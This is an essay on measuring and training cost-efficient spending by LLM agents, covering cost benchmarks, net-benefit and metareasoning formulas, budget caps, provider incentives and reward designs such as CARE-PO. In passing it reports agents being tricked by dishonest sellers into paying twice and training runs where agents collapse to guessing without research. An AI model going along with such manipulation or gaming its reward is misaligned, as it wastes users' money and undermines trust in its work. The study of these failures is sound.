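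Michelini and Neubig's *The OpenHands Index* measures cost and running time so that people can pick the model that fits their tasks. It relies on buyers to act on those measurements. Three months after the launch, Claude Opus 4.7 was in first place, and a DeepSeek model at a tenth of Claude's price was "very solid". Some readers will have switched to the cheaper model, but an employer that sets its engineers minimum spending targets has no reason to switch.

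Lowering an agent's reported cost can also shift costs to where the benchmark doesn't measure them. An agent that leaves all its checking to the user has a lower token bill, but the user spends an afternoon checking its work. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) notes that costs differ in unit, in where they arise and in who bears them, and recommends publishing the raw measures before combining them so that such transfers stay visible.

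### Tests in which overspending lowers the score

*Competing at Every Price Point* works out its penalty from the average amount an agent spends per question on calls to language models:

penalty = max(0, spending − $0.355) / $0.0355

The score measures its cost penalty in fully wrong answers. An agent that averages 42.6 cents per question loses the equivalent of two correct answers from its batch, while agents that average 5 cents and 35 cents lose nothing. The score treats searches and other tools as free "in unlimited quantity". This matters because the researchers use the score to improve their agents over many rounds, and an agent can raise its score by replacing a model call with any number of searches. OpenAI and Anthropic charge a cent per search, so a real user would notice the added cost.

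A pass-or-fail budget, like the one in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, also misses some waste, because it treats all spending below the limit the same. How much it misses depends on how tight the limit is.

Wu and colleagues set tight budgets in EcoAgent-Bench, which has 304 tasks and a price list in made-up units: 18 for a search of local documents, 22 to read one, 260 for an automated deep-research service and 520 to call a human. In one task, the agent has to find out who introduced a 14th-century system of musical notation. The answer is in a local document and can be found for 82, within the budget of 90. An agent that orders deep research spends 364, so it fails even though its answer is right. Other tasks require the expensive service, so an agent that never pays for it fails those.

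An agent's overall score can hide overspending when few tasks reward saving. Wu and colleagues' benchmark has two groups of tasks, and the much smaller one mainly rewards saving. They wrote a script that always ordered deep research and could then read the answer key. It passed 76% of all tasks but only 12% of the smaller group. They therefore also report the lower of each agent's two group scores.

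When language models chose among these priced tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro went over budget on 99% of the tasks that had a cheap answer, and Claude Sonnet did on 74%. When Wu and colleagues raised the budget on those tasks from 90 to 480, Gemini's average spending rose from 116 to 248, although the cheap evidence was still enough. Newer models may well do better, but the result shows why a generous budget is a poor test of whether a model avoids unnecessary spending.

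CostBench measures whether an agent finishes a task and whether it does so at the lowest cost. Its travel tasks have several routes to the same answer, and the agent can see each tool's price. On five-step tasks, GPT-4o reached the right answer 90% of the time but took the cheapest route only 14% of the time. GPT-5 took the cheapest route 96% of the time on those tasks, but less than 75% of the time on the longest tasks and about 35% when prices changed partway through. If the benchmark had checked only the answers, GPT-4o and GPT-5 would have scored two points apart.

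However, the strict pass mark exaggerates the loss, because a route that costs a fraction of a unit too much fails just as one that repeats an expensive step does. GPT-4o's routes cost an average of about 1.2 units more than necessary, while a single basic step cost between 15 and 25.

### The Agent Money Benchmark

Most of these tests use made-up prices. In November 2026, Chen, Hsieh and Fu published one with real payments, in which agents paid for data in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. They tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks and 76 research questions, for a total of 1,872 runs. Chen, Hsieh and Fu all work for BlockRun, a company that sells access to models, and the agents reached all 12 models through its gateway. BlockRun gains if more people let agents spend money, though it has no obvious stake in a particular model winning.

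In the payment tasks, an agent has a budget of a few cents, buys data from simulated sellers, answers a question and files an expense report. A program compares the payments with the sellers' quotes, the deliveries and the report. In 26 of the tasks, the main difficulty is a dishonest seller.

Of the 960 payment runs, 175 failed, and 119 of those involved a payment or budget error. Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra made no such errors and failed one task each, while GPT-6 Luna failed 44 of the 80 tasks. The most effective trick was asking agents to pay again for data they had already bought, which worked in 52 of 108 encounters. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of these requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Agents accepted prices above the seller's list price less often, in 60 of 343 encounters.

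These failures aren't always expensive. In one published example, a seller asked both Claude models for another tenth of a cent for a company filing. Sonnet paid it and failed the task, spending 1.3 cents in total. Opus bought the filing from a different seller for one cent and passed, spending 2.2 cents in total. The test penalises paying a dishonest charge, as a client would surely want, but the run that passed cost more.

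In the research questions, agents use live data to explain, for instance, why the odds of an interest-rate cut moved. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored the answers out of 100, and the researchers then reviewed every score by hand. That review matters because DeepSeek V4 Pro was also one of the 12 models under test. The cost of a run is

C = data purchases + Σ (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

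where the sum runs over every call to the model. Running the model (inference) made up between 58.4% and 99.9% of research spending, depending on the model. Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of 0.68 cents per question on data and $2.20 on inference. The client's budget covers only the data, so it limits less than 1% of what a client of Fable would pay. A max_cost that covered only purchases would leave the same gap.

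The formula has no separate price for cached input, so it may overstate inference cost. But even if Fable's true inference cost were a seventh of the formula's estimate, inference would still be about 98% of the total. The 58.4% figure, which comes from GPT-6 Luna, is less certain.

#### The waste formula

Chen, Hsieh and Fu then estimate how much of the money was wasted. A failed payment task counts as wasted in full, including its inference. A research answer that scores 80 counts as 20% wasted. For each kind of task, the wasted share is

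r = Σ (C × u) / Σ C

where C is the cost of a run and u the fraction of it that counts as wasted. They assume that a client splits $100 equally between payments and research. For Claude Fable 5.2, with 2.7% wasted on payments and 39.2% on research, that gives

50 × 0.027 + 50 × 0.392 = 1.35 + 19.60 = $20.95

or about $21 per $100, the lowest of the 12. The highest was $70.8, for GPT-6 Luna. With one run per task the estimates are rough: Fable's 95% interval runs from $12.5 to $29.4 and overlaps those of the next two models.

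Fable's answers missed only 26.4% of the available points on average. The wasted share of its spending is higher because it spent more on the questions it answered badly, as all 12 models did. GPT-6 Astra missed 31% of the points, but 65.5% of its research spending counts as wasted.

The equal split also affects the ranking. Pooling each model's actual spending instead puts Claude Opus 5.5 first, with 20.2% wasted, and Fable second, with 24.4%. Fable wasted a smaller share on both kinds of task, but Opus spent a larger share of its money on payments, where little was wasted.

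#### What the formula misses

The waste measure u is zero for any perfect answer, whatever it cost. It is therefore the same for an agent that earns 100 points for 10 cents and one that earns 100 points for $10.

The formula can even make an agent look less wasteful when it overspends. If an agent spends $1 on each of two questions, answering one perfectly and scoring zero on the other, half of its money counts as wasted. If it spends another $10 on pointless reasoning for the perfect answer, the total rises to $12 but the waste is still $1, so the wasted share falls from 50% to about 8%.

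Since the result is a share of spending, it also leaves out how much a model costs in the first place:

| Model | Research score out of 100 | Cost per research question | Estimated waste per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.6 | $2.21 | $21.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.4 | $0.29 | $24.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.8 | $1.43 | $32.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54.3 | $0.24 | $58.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42.4 | $0.03 | $70.8 |

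These five models form the cost–accuracy frontier for the research questions. Fable has the lowest estimated waste and scores about five points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol, but it costs $1.92 more per question. In dollars, the average waste per research question, by the researchers' measure, is $0.87 for Fable and $0.14 for Sol. A client with a lot at stake might still choose Fable, but one with thousands of routine questions probably wouldn't.

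The benchmark's own records could help fill this gap. All 12 models answered the same 76 questions, so the researchers could compare each run with the cheapest one that scored at least as well and count the difference in cost as possible waste. The cheapest run might just have been lucky, so they would need several runs of each model before penalizing the other models for the difference.

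## Deciding how much a cost should weigh

Whether Claude Fable 5.2's better research answers are worth their higher price depends on how the client will use them, which no leaderboard can measure. Someone has to choose how much weight to give the cost, and there is a fairly simple way to work it out.

### Net benefit

Put everything in dollars:

net benefit = p × V − C − w × t

Here p is the chance that the run succeeds, V is what success is worth to the user, C is the money spent, t is the time the user spends waiting and w is the value of that time per hour.

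Suppose an agent can do a job in two ways. A $1 run succeeds 70% of the time and a $5 run succeeds 85% of the time. If waiting costs nothing, the dearer run is better when

0.85V − 5 > 0.70V − 1, which means V > 4 / 0.15 ≈ $26.67

| Success is worth | Net benefit of the $1 run | Net benefit of the $5 run |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $13 | $12 |
| $40 | $27 | $29 |

Suppose a developer trains the agent with one fixed cost weight, λ, so that the reward is 1 for success minus λ for every dollar spent. The agent will favour the $5 run if λ is below 0.15 / 4 = 0.0375, and the $1 run if λ is above it. Both users get the same run, so compared with the run that suits them better, the $20 user loses $1 per job if it is the $5 run, and the $40 user loses $2 per job if it is the $1 run. Choosing a cost weight means choosing a value for success, because the right weight for each user is 1/V, which is 0.05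 for the $20 user and 0.025 for the $40 user.

Waiting time can change which run is better for the user. If the $5 run takes ten minutes longer and the user values that time at $18 an hour, the wait adds $3 to its cost. The threshold rises to $46.67, so the $40 user is now better off with the cheap run too.

Failure can also cost more than the price of the run. If success is worth $20 but a wrong result would do $10 of damage, then $30 is at stake and the more expensive run is better. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) calls the amount a user would pay to avoid one mistake the "price of error". It compares six models on difficult maths questions. When waiting was free, reasoning models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than a cent. That threshold rose to $10 when waiting cost $10 a minute.

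Zellinger and Thomson conclude that people automating meaningful work should usually pick the most powerful model, because mistakes cost far more than tokens. That is good advice for single questions that cost almost nothing to answer, but less safe for an agent whose run costs several dollars on a job worth $20.

They also use medical diagnosis to show how to estimate the price of an error. A malpractice suit costs about $500,000, and by their figures roughly one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to one, which gives $333 per error. This counts only what the doctor's side pays. A patient would put a much higher price on a missed cancer, so even a careful estimate depends on whose costs it includes.

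### When to stop working

An agent seldom chooses between two complete runs. It decides after each step whether to take another. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out a rule for such decisions around 1990, in a theory called rational metareasoning, which means reasoning about how much to reason. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write the value of a computation c as

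VOC(c, b) = E[ max_a′ E(U(a′) | b′) − max_a E(U(a) | b) ] − cost(c)

The agent's current beliefs are b, and b′ is what it would believe after computation c. Each "max" term is the expected value, U, of the best action given the beliefs in that term. So the formula is the expected improvement in the agent's decision minus the cost of getting it. The agent keeps computing while some computation has a positive value, and otherwise acts.

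Say the agent has a draft patch that is 70% likely to work, and $4 of further testing and repair would raise that to 85%. The extra work is worth 0.15 × $20 = $3 to a user who values a working patch at $20, so the agent should stop. It is worth $6 to a user who values a working patch at $40, so the agent should go on.

The rule ignores money already spent. An agent that has spent $30 on a job worth $20 should still spend another dollar if that dollar brings a 50% chance of success, because the $30 is gone either way. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves that an agent following the best possible policy spends no more on average than perfect information would be worth. A single run can cost much more. In the paper's example, an agent tests an option that is either slightly better or slightly worse than the alternative, and the results keep cancelling out. Each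 further test is worth paying for, and there is no upper limit on how many the agent may need. A user who can't afford an unlucky run therefore needs a spending cap, even if the agent reasons perfectly.

Agents that look only one step ahead make the opposite mistake and stop too early. Suppose reading a log and running a test cost $1 each, and neither helps alone, but together they raise the chance of success from 70% to 90%. For the $20 user, taking both steps adds $4 in expected value for $2. An agent that values each step separately calculates that either one would cost $1 and gain nothing, so it stops. Hay and colleagues note that this rule "has a tendency to stop too early", and they prove that it never continues when the best policy would stop. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the full definition, which also counts the gains from the steps that would follow.

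De Sabbata and colleagues built a version of the rule into training. They rewarded a chain of reasoning for making the correct answer more likely and penalized it for its length. The trained models wrote less on easy questions than on hard ones, as they should. But the researchers used the same penalty weight throughout, which they chose to put the two parts of the reward on a similar scale. The penalty per token would therefore be the same for a trivia question and an equally hard question about a drug dose.

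### Inferring the weight from context

An assistant can often guess how much a job is worth to the user. Someone whose online shop has gone down will pay more for help than someone tidying up a hobby project. Guessing takes none of the user's time, and it works well enough when the stakes are clear and a wrong guess would do little harm.

Models may be poor at acting on such a guess. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models maths exams in which all the questions shared one token budget. Each question showed its point value, from 1 to 15, and the aim was to score as many points as possible. On exams of 20 questions, the correlation between a question's points and the tokens a model spent on it was only 0.11. Token use correlated more strongly with the question's position in the exam (−0.48), because the models worked roughly in order and ran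 short. When told to plan, the models spread their effort more evenly but didn't direct it to the valuable questions.

Five of the seven models were fairly small ones that anyone can download, and the other two were previews of DeepSeek V4, so the best current models may do better. Still, a model that neglects a value given with the question is unlikely to respond properly to one it has to infer.

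A wrong guess is also hard for the user to notice. The $20 user who gets the $5 run sees a good result and a slightly higher bill, with no sign that the agent overestimated the job's value. An agent might judge that value by the wrong clue and spend freely on a trivial request because it came from a bank.

### Asking the user

The agent could ask the user, "Is this worth a few extra dollars to get right?" It should ask only if the answer might change what it does, and improve the result enough to justify the user's trouble. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule. The agent estimates how well it could do after hearing each likely answer, averages those estimates, and subtracts how well it would do without asking. It asks if the difference exceeds the burden of the question on the user.

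Take an agent that thinks the user is equally likely to be the $20 user or the $40 user. Without asking, its best choice is the $5 run, with an expected net benefit of

($12 + $29) / 2 = $20.50

If it knew which user it had, it could pick the right run each time and expect

($13 + $29) / 2 = $21.00

The answer to the agent's question is worth 50 cents. If the user values their time at $30 an hour, a question that takes two minutes to read, consider and answer uses $1 of their time, which is more than the answer is worth. But if the agent remembers the answer and uses it for 20 similar jobs, the answer is worth $10. Questions about money therefore make most sense before a big job, or once at the start of a long working relationship.

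Dong and colleagues tested their rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the researchers supplied the cost of a question themselves. A real agent would need to know how much its user minds being interrupted before it could decide whether to ask how much some other cost matters to them.

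The rule also did less well in a later test. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) measured the burden that agents' questions put on simulated customers of shops, airlines and phone companies. Each question counted as one unit, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to another if the agent could have found the answer elsewhere. When two conversations had the same number of questions, human judges agreed with this measure 75% of the time about which took more effort. An adapted version of Dong and colleagues' rule put slightly more burden on customers than letting agents ask freely, and earned less reward.

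Simply limiting the number of questions did more. Without a limit, agents asked 2.84 questions per session across eight models. Allowing only one to three questions cut the burden by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the reward. Having the agent check each question against a record of the user's earlier answers cut the burden by another 13%. Zhang and colleagues don't say which limit is best. They report reward and burden separately because users value their attention differently, and they give the break-even point at which a user should prefer the agent that asks fewer questions.

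The cost of a question also depends on when the agent asks it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) counts the interruption, the time spent answering and the delay to the job as separate costs, and gives delay more weight when the job is urgent. The user is probably still at the screen when the agent sends its first reply, but a question asked at midnight may hold up the work until morning.

### Letting the user choose an effort setting

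With an effort setting, the user decides once how much a cost should weigh, and that choice holds until they change it. This suits people who know their work, pay their own bill and do many similar jobs.

A "high" setting specifies an amount of work, but the user needs to know how much that work will improve the result. To choose between the two runs in the example, the user has to know that extra effort raises the chance of success from 70% to 85%, which few users would know. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a higher setting often did not improve accuracy. A single setting also applies to tasks of very different value. Someone who chooses "high" for a tax return and then asks for a birthday rhyme gets unnecessarily careful reasoning about the rhyme.

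*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that one trial run costing 11 cents predicted what a new coding task would cost under other effort settings and wordings of the request, with a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% without a trial. A product could use such a trial to show an expected price next to each setting, though it would still have to estimate the chance of success.

Most people probably keep the default setting, so whoever chooses it decides for them how much a cost should weigh. A provider can change the default later, as Anthropic did in 2026 with the effort setting of its coding agent, Claude Code.

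### Capping the budget

A spending cap works without estimating the chance of success or interrupting the user. The programmer Willison (2026) argued in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that services that charge by usage should stop at a set monthly amount unless the customer opts out. Agents make it easy to start programs that cost money, and a warning email doesn't help someone who is asleep. The accounting agent with the corrupted record would have run up its bill before most people had read the warning.

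The usual objection to a hard cap is that it breaks running services, and businesses don't want their websites to show customers an error because a budget ran out. Willison expects most businesses would still prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000, and proposes a prominent checkbox for those that wouldn't.

Willison offers no data for that expectation, and whether a cap is worthwhile depends on the business. Say a shop takes $2,000 a day through its website, and a cap would wrongly shut the site for one day a year. If a runaway bill of $10,000 would otherwise come once in ten years, the cap costs the shop $2,000 a year and saves it $1,000 a year on average. A student with a hobby site would lose almost nothing if it went down, but the bill could ruin them. This supports Willison's choice of default, because the shop is much more likely than the student to read the settings.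 Narrower caps also weaken the objection. Google Cloud's caps, launched in July 2026, apply to particular services within a project, so a shop could cap an experiment and leave its checkout running. In September, Amazon's cloud service introduced a monthly limit that pauses the project, available at first to a limited number of customers.

A cap limits the loss but doesn't prevent waste below it. With a $10 cap, the $20 user still gets the $5 run when the $1 run would have been better. OpenAI's max_cost field has the same weakness. If the cap is lowered to $4, an agent that starts the $5 run will stop before finishing and the user will pay $4 for no result, so the agent has to know its limit and plan for it.

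Limits on reasoning can do similar damage. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six reasoning models under limits of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Their accuracy on maths problems fell substantially as the limits tightened, and models that normally reasoned more concisely tended to lose less.

A single cap that covers many jobs does imply a cost weight, because a dollar spent on one job is no longer available for the others. Economists call this weight a shadow price. An agent that divided its budget well would stop working on each job when the next dollar would do more good on another. *R^3-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 do this. Each model got six problems and one budget, equal to either 20% or 80% of what it would normally use. The researchers then calculated the best way to divide that budget,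 based on how the same model had done on each problem alone. The calculated division scored higher than the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons.

Some of that gap is unavoidable because the calculation had the benefit of hindsight. When models missed problems under the tight budget, they had most often used up their allowance on other problems. Under the looser budget, they more often stopped partway through problems they had solved before. Users who rely on a monthly cap to make an agent economical may therefore find that it does too much work on some jobs and leaves others unfinished.

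These methods work better in combination. A cap can protect against disaster, an effort setting can cover routine work, and a question is worth the user's time when a job is large and its value is unclear. The agent still has to infer the rest, since nobody will specify the trade-off for every small decision.

### Who should set the weight

Providers choose the defaults, and they have money at stake. Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Games*, show that competition only partly stops a provider that charges by the token from making runs longer than they need to be. In their example, a provider can answer with 70% accuracy at a cost to itself of $0.25, or with 90% accuracy at a cost of $1. It adds a 25% margin. The user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. The paper's figures imply the following:

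| Mode | User's value after paying | Provider's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little reasoning | $1.09 | $0.06 | $1.15 |
| Much reasoning | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |

The user is better off with little reasoning, but the provider earns four times as much from the more expensive mode, which uses more. The provider can switch to that mode and keep the customer because its only rival's best offer is worth just 38 cents to the user. In simulated markets built from the measured performance of small open models, the best possible total was up to 19% higher than what the market delivered.

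Artola Velasco and colleagues propose an auction in which providers bid a quality and a price, and the one offering the best value wins. The user pays an amount that leaves them with the value the runner-up offered. The winner keeps any further gain, so it has no reason to add useless reasoning. This maximises the total value to user and provider, but the user may not benefit. In the example above, the runner-up's best bid would leave the user with 50 cents, 5 cents less than in the wasteful market, and the winning provider would get the other 65 cents.

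A flat subscription reverses the incentive. Economists call it moral hazard when one party acts for another who can't see what it does. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates it with a gold miner on a fixed wage, who gains nothing from hard work and so does little. A provider on a flat fee is in a similar position, because it pays for every token and earns the same whether an answer takes ten seconds of computing or ten minutes, at least until disappointed subscribers leave.

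Could users pay for results instead? In August 2026 Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, modelled a principal who sees only the quality of the finished work, while the agent privately chooses which language model to use and how many tokens to spend. Quality rises with tokens but levels off:

q(x) = M × (1 − e^(−kx))

Here x is the number of tokens, M is the best quality the model can reach and k is how quickly it gets there. The agent receives a share α of the value and pays c per token, so it stops when another token would cost more than the agent's share of the improvement:

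x* = (1/k) × ln(αMk / c)

Paying the agent a share of the result removes its reason to pad, because it now pays for the extra tokens itself. But this also gives the agent a reason to stop too soon, since it bears the whole cost of each token and gets only part of the benefit. The share that leaves the principal best off is α = √(c / Mk). At that share, the agent uses exactly half the tokens that would maximise the two parties' combined gain.

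A larger share also leads the agent to use a better model. With two small Llama models on maths problems, the theory predicted that the agent would switch to the stronger one at a share of 37%, and a learning algorithm acting as the agent switched at 41%. The main theoretical model assumes that the principal can check quality for free, which is realistic for maths answers and code with good tests but much less so for a legal memo.

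Whatever the contract, the user needs an honest count of what the agent used. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the same text can be divided into tokens in different ways, so a provider could bill a four-token phrase as seven. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) proposes charging by the character, which removes the gain from that trick, though a provider would still earn more from a wordier answer. Hidden reasoning is harder to check because the customer never sees the text. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed that a dishonest provider could inflate its bills despite three methods for auditing token counts, because each method relies on evidence that the provider supplies. They recommend using evidence the provider doesn't control, such as having a third party run the model again. This research doesn't accuse any particular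 company of overcharging.

For these reasons, whoever pays and benefits should set the weight rather than the provider, though the provider should supply a default and disclose it. When an employer pays and an employee gives the instructions, the employer can set the cap, but the employee usually knows better what a particular job is worth.

### Should money stay out of helpfulness?

Someone could accept all of this and still object to training assistants to consider users' money. Users know their own budgets and can set their own limits. An assistant that tries to limit their spending may skimp on work they wanted, and a provider with a stake in the bill shouldn't decide what counts as thrifty. On this view, a model should do the best work it can within whatever limit the user gives it.

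This is nearly right for ordinary chat, because almost any improvement is worth having when an answer costs a cent or two. With agents, users can also save money by writing a more detailed request. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* found that cutting a full specification down to a plain description of the problem raised token use by about 30%.

But a user sets a limit before the work starts, when they know least about it. Bai and colleagues note that users of coding agents learn the price only when the task ends. Most spending decisions come up during the run, when only the agent is there to judge whether another search is likely to help, and the user can't write a limit for each turn. An agent that gives no weight to money will treat any money left under the cap as free, which may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro spent more on EcoAgent-Bench when its budget rose.

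The objection is strongest against building a single price into a model, because the provider would then be choosing the same trade-off for the $20 user and the $40 user. It doesn't count against training a model to take a price from each user and act on it, spending $1 for one of them and $5 for the other.

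## Training an assistant to spend well

The simplest way to make a model take a user's price into account is to write the price into its instructions, without further training. If that worked, developers would not need a new reward, and each user could state their own price.

### Telling the model the price

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tried this with six openly available models of 3 to 120 billion parameters. Each model had to describe 500 things that people had mentioned to ChatGPT, and could run a web search for any of them. Before each question, the prompt gave the price of a search, the total budget of $10,000, the number of questions answered and searches made so far, and how many more searches the model could afford. The researchers varied the price from $0 to $10,000 a search. The budget covers searches for all 500 questions at $20 each, but only 200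 at $50.

Most models searched less as the price rose, but they still went over budget. Llama 3.2 and Mistral Small 3.1 reacted only weakly to the price. When the researchers left out the number of searches remaining, none of the six models controlled its spending. That number is easy to calculate. After 120 searches at $50 each, $4,000 is left, enough for 80 more. But the models had little room to work it out because their output was limited to 512 tokens.

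The models were also poor at choosing which questions to spend money on, even GPT-5.5, which Wu and colleagues tested without a budget. It searched for 32% of the items and got an average factual score of 0.85, the same as when it couldn't search. It would have scored 0.94 if it had searched only where searching improved the answer. Choosing that well would require hindsight, and some of the gap is probably luck, since the model's answers vary from one try to the next.

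In *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026), stating a budget in the prompt did no better. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, made slightly more tool calls with the budget than without it, averaging 8.50 per question instead of 8.26, and its success rate fell from 40.2% to 35.4%.

Stronger models can do better, as GPT-5 did on CostBench's five-step tasks, though it usually missed the cheapest route when prices changed partway through. Stating the price may be enough to get a strong model to spend well on a short job, but users can't rely on that for a long one.

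In their own remedy, Wu and colleagues leave the model unchanged and train a small classifier on its internal representation of a question to predict whether it needs help answering. They then allot searches to the questions with the greatest predicted need. With searches allowed for only 40% of the questions, this raised Gemma 3's score from 0.67 to 0.71. The comparison favours the classifier because it ranked all the questions before any searches were made, while the model took them in order without seeing later ones, as an agent in use would have to.

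### Subtracting the cost

A developer who wants the model itself to learn thrift has to change the reward. The obvious change is to subtract the cost:

reward = S − λ × C

S is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is its cost in dollars, and λ is the cost weight. With λ at 0.25, a successful run that costs $5 and a failed run that costs 10 cents score

1 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.25 and 0 − 0.25 × 0.10 = −0.025

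The failed run has the higher score, so training makes the agent more likely to give up.

The formula works here if its weight matches what the job is worth to the user. A weight of 0.25 per dollar means that success is worth $4, and a user who values a job at $4 shouldn't pay $5 for it. For a user who values the job at $20, that weight gives the wrong reward. The right weight is 0.05, which gives the successful run a score of 0.75 and the failed one −0.005. A developer who applies one weight to every task will teach the agent to abandon some jobs that were worth finishing.

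Even the right weight can cause trouble early in training. Suppose the agent at first succeeds in only 10% of its $5 runs. For the $20 user, these runs score 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15 on average, so quitting after 10 cents is better for now. But an agent that quits doesn't get the practice that might have raised its success rate to 85%. A developer could avoid this by training for success first and adding the cost later.

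Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAO-ARAG*, show what happens as the weight increases. They trained a planner that decides how to answer each question, for example by rewording it, searching Wikipedia or having another model select the useful documents. Apart from a penalty for plans that can't run, the reward was

reward = answer quality − α × (token cost + extra rounds + search)

Each of the three costs was scaled to between 0 and 1. With α at zero, training raised quality by four points out of 100 and raised the token cost per question by 75%, from $0.00064 to $0.00112. Larger values of α lowered the cost, but above 0.2 quality fell quickly because the planner's workflows became too simple.

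Converting α into dollars makes this less surprising. The researchers set the most expensive workflow, which uses about 0.06 cents' worth of tokens, to count as 1. At α = 0.2, the reward therefore values a perfect answer at

0.06 / 0.2 = 0.3 cents

Hardly any user would value an answer so little. A search also counts as 1, the same as 0.06 cents of tokens, but OpenAI and Anthropic charge a cent per search, about 17 times as much. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all three costs could be expressed in money, but chose to treat them as equally important for their study.

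### Rewarding thrift only when the run succeeds

To stop the agent from giving up, a developer can multiply success by a factor that depends on cost:

reward = S × f(C)

Suppose f is 1 for the cheapest runs and falls to 0.8 for the most expensive. Every failed run scores 0 and every successful one scores at least 0.8, so giving up never scores higher than finishing the job.

But training raises the average reward over many runs, and on average a less reliable way of working can still win. If a cheap method succeeds 75% of the time and an expensive one 90%, they score

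0.75 × 1 = 0.75 and 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.72

Training therefore favours the cheap method. If that method costs $1 and the expensive one costs $3, this is the wrong choice for the user who values success at $20, whose net benefit is $14 from the cheap method and $15 from the expensive one. Raising the lowest factor to 0.9 would fix this example, since the expensive method would then score 0.81, but it would also weaken the agent's incentive to save money.

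Failed runs are a separate problem because they score 0 however long they last. Suppose a stuck agent has a 1% chance of success if it spends another $10. Continuing raises its expected reward by at least 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, and it loses no reward if it fails. A user who values success at $20 would pay $10 for a chance worth 20 cents.

### Comparing runs of the same task

Some tasks need 3 tool calls and others need 30, so a fixed charge per call is harder on the difficult ones. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, avoids this by having the model attempt the same task several times and comparing the attempts with each other:

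advantage = (reward of this run − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes runs with a positive advantage more likely and runs with a negative advantage less likely. If every run on a hard task takes about 30 calls, the number of calls doesn't give any run a lower advantage than the others.

OTC-PO, a method that Hongru Wang and colleagues published in 2025, adds a reward for making fewer tool calls. According to Ye and colleagues, it compares runs with the correct run in the group that made the fewest calls. They tested their own version on GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require an agent to search the web, read files and run programs. Models trained with it made 39% to 50% fewer calls, depending on their size, and success rates rose slightly.

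This standard is weak because it gets stricter during training. If the shortest correct run uses six calls, the agent learns to use about six. Then one run succeeds with four, and six counts as too many. Eventually a run guesses the right answer without making any calls. In the 27-billion-parameter model, Ye and colleagues saw the average fall to 0.01 calls per run after 300 training steps. Once no run in a group makes any calls, the runs don't differ on this measure, so the call reward can't teach the agent to start making calls again.

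### CARE-PO

Ye and colleagues' own method, CARE-PO, sets the standard before training starts. They first used a language model to examine 221 GAIA runs by two Qwen3.5 models. It classified 68% of the tool calls as ones that could be removed or merged without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. Some calls returned no new information, and others repeated an earlier call. In 76 runs, the agent also came across a useful clue and ignored it.

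To set the standard, a language model takes a successful run of each training task, reduces it to the steps that were really needed, and lists the evidence those steps found. The number of steps becomes the task's reference budget, B. A second prompt checks that B is achievable. The cost of a run is then

u = (calls + repeated calls) / B + (1 − coverage)

Coverage is the share of the listed evidence that the run found. A repeated call counts twice, and missing evidence counts as spending, so an agent can't look thrifty by skipping the research. The reward is

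reward = [S + (1 − S) × b × coverage] × [1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ(1 − u))]

The first bracket is 1 for a success and a small credit for the evidence found for a failure, with b at most 0.30. The second bracket falls smoothly from nearly 1.5 for very cheap runs to nearly 0.5 for very expensive ones (tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1). A failure can therefore score at most 0.45, while any success scores at least 0.5.

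The number γ sets how steeply the reward falls with each call, and it depends on a tag in the prompt. With the tag "low", γ is 1.5, and with "high" it is two-thirds, so near the reference budget a call costs 2.25 times as much under "low". For a task with a reference budget of four calls, the formula gives these scores:

| Run | "Low" tag | "High" tag |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with 2 calls, all evidence found | 1.32 | 1.16 |
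| Succeeds with 4 calls, all evidence found | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Succeeds with 8 calls, all evidence found, no repeats | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Succeeds with no calls and no evidence | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fails with no calls and no evidence | 0 | 0 |

In the fourth row, an agent that already knows the answer scores lower if it answers straight away than if it makes two calls to confirm it. This protects against the collapse that Ye and colleagues saw with OTC-PO, but users may pay for searches they didn't need.

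As a further protection, each group includes the original successful run along with eight attempts by the agent. If the agent's attempts mostly fail, the original run scores above average, and training pushes the agent back towards doing the research.

Ye and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 on 300 tasks and tested them on 165 GAIA questions, three times each:

| Model size | Before training | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, "low" | CARE-PO, "high" |
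|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5%, 8.3 calls | 28.1%, 4.1 calls | 31.9%, 5.0 calls | 31.9%, 7.6 calls |
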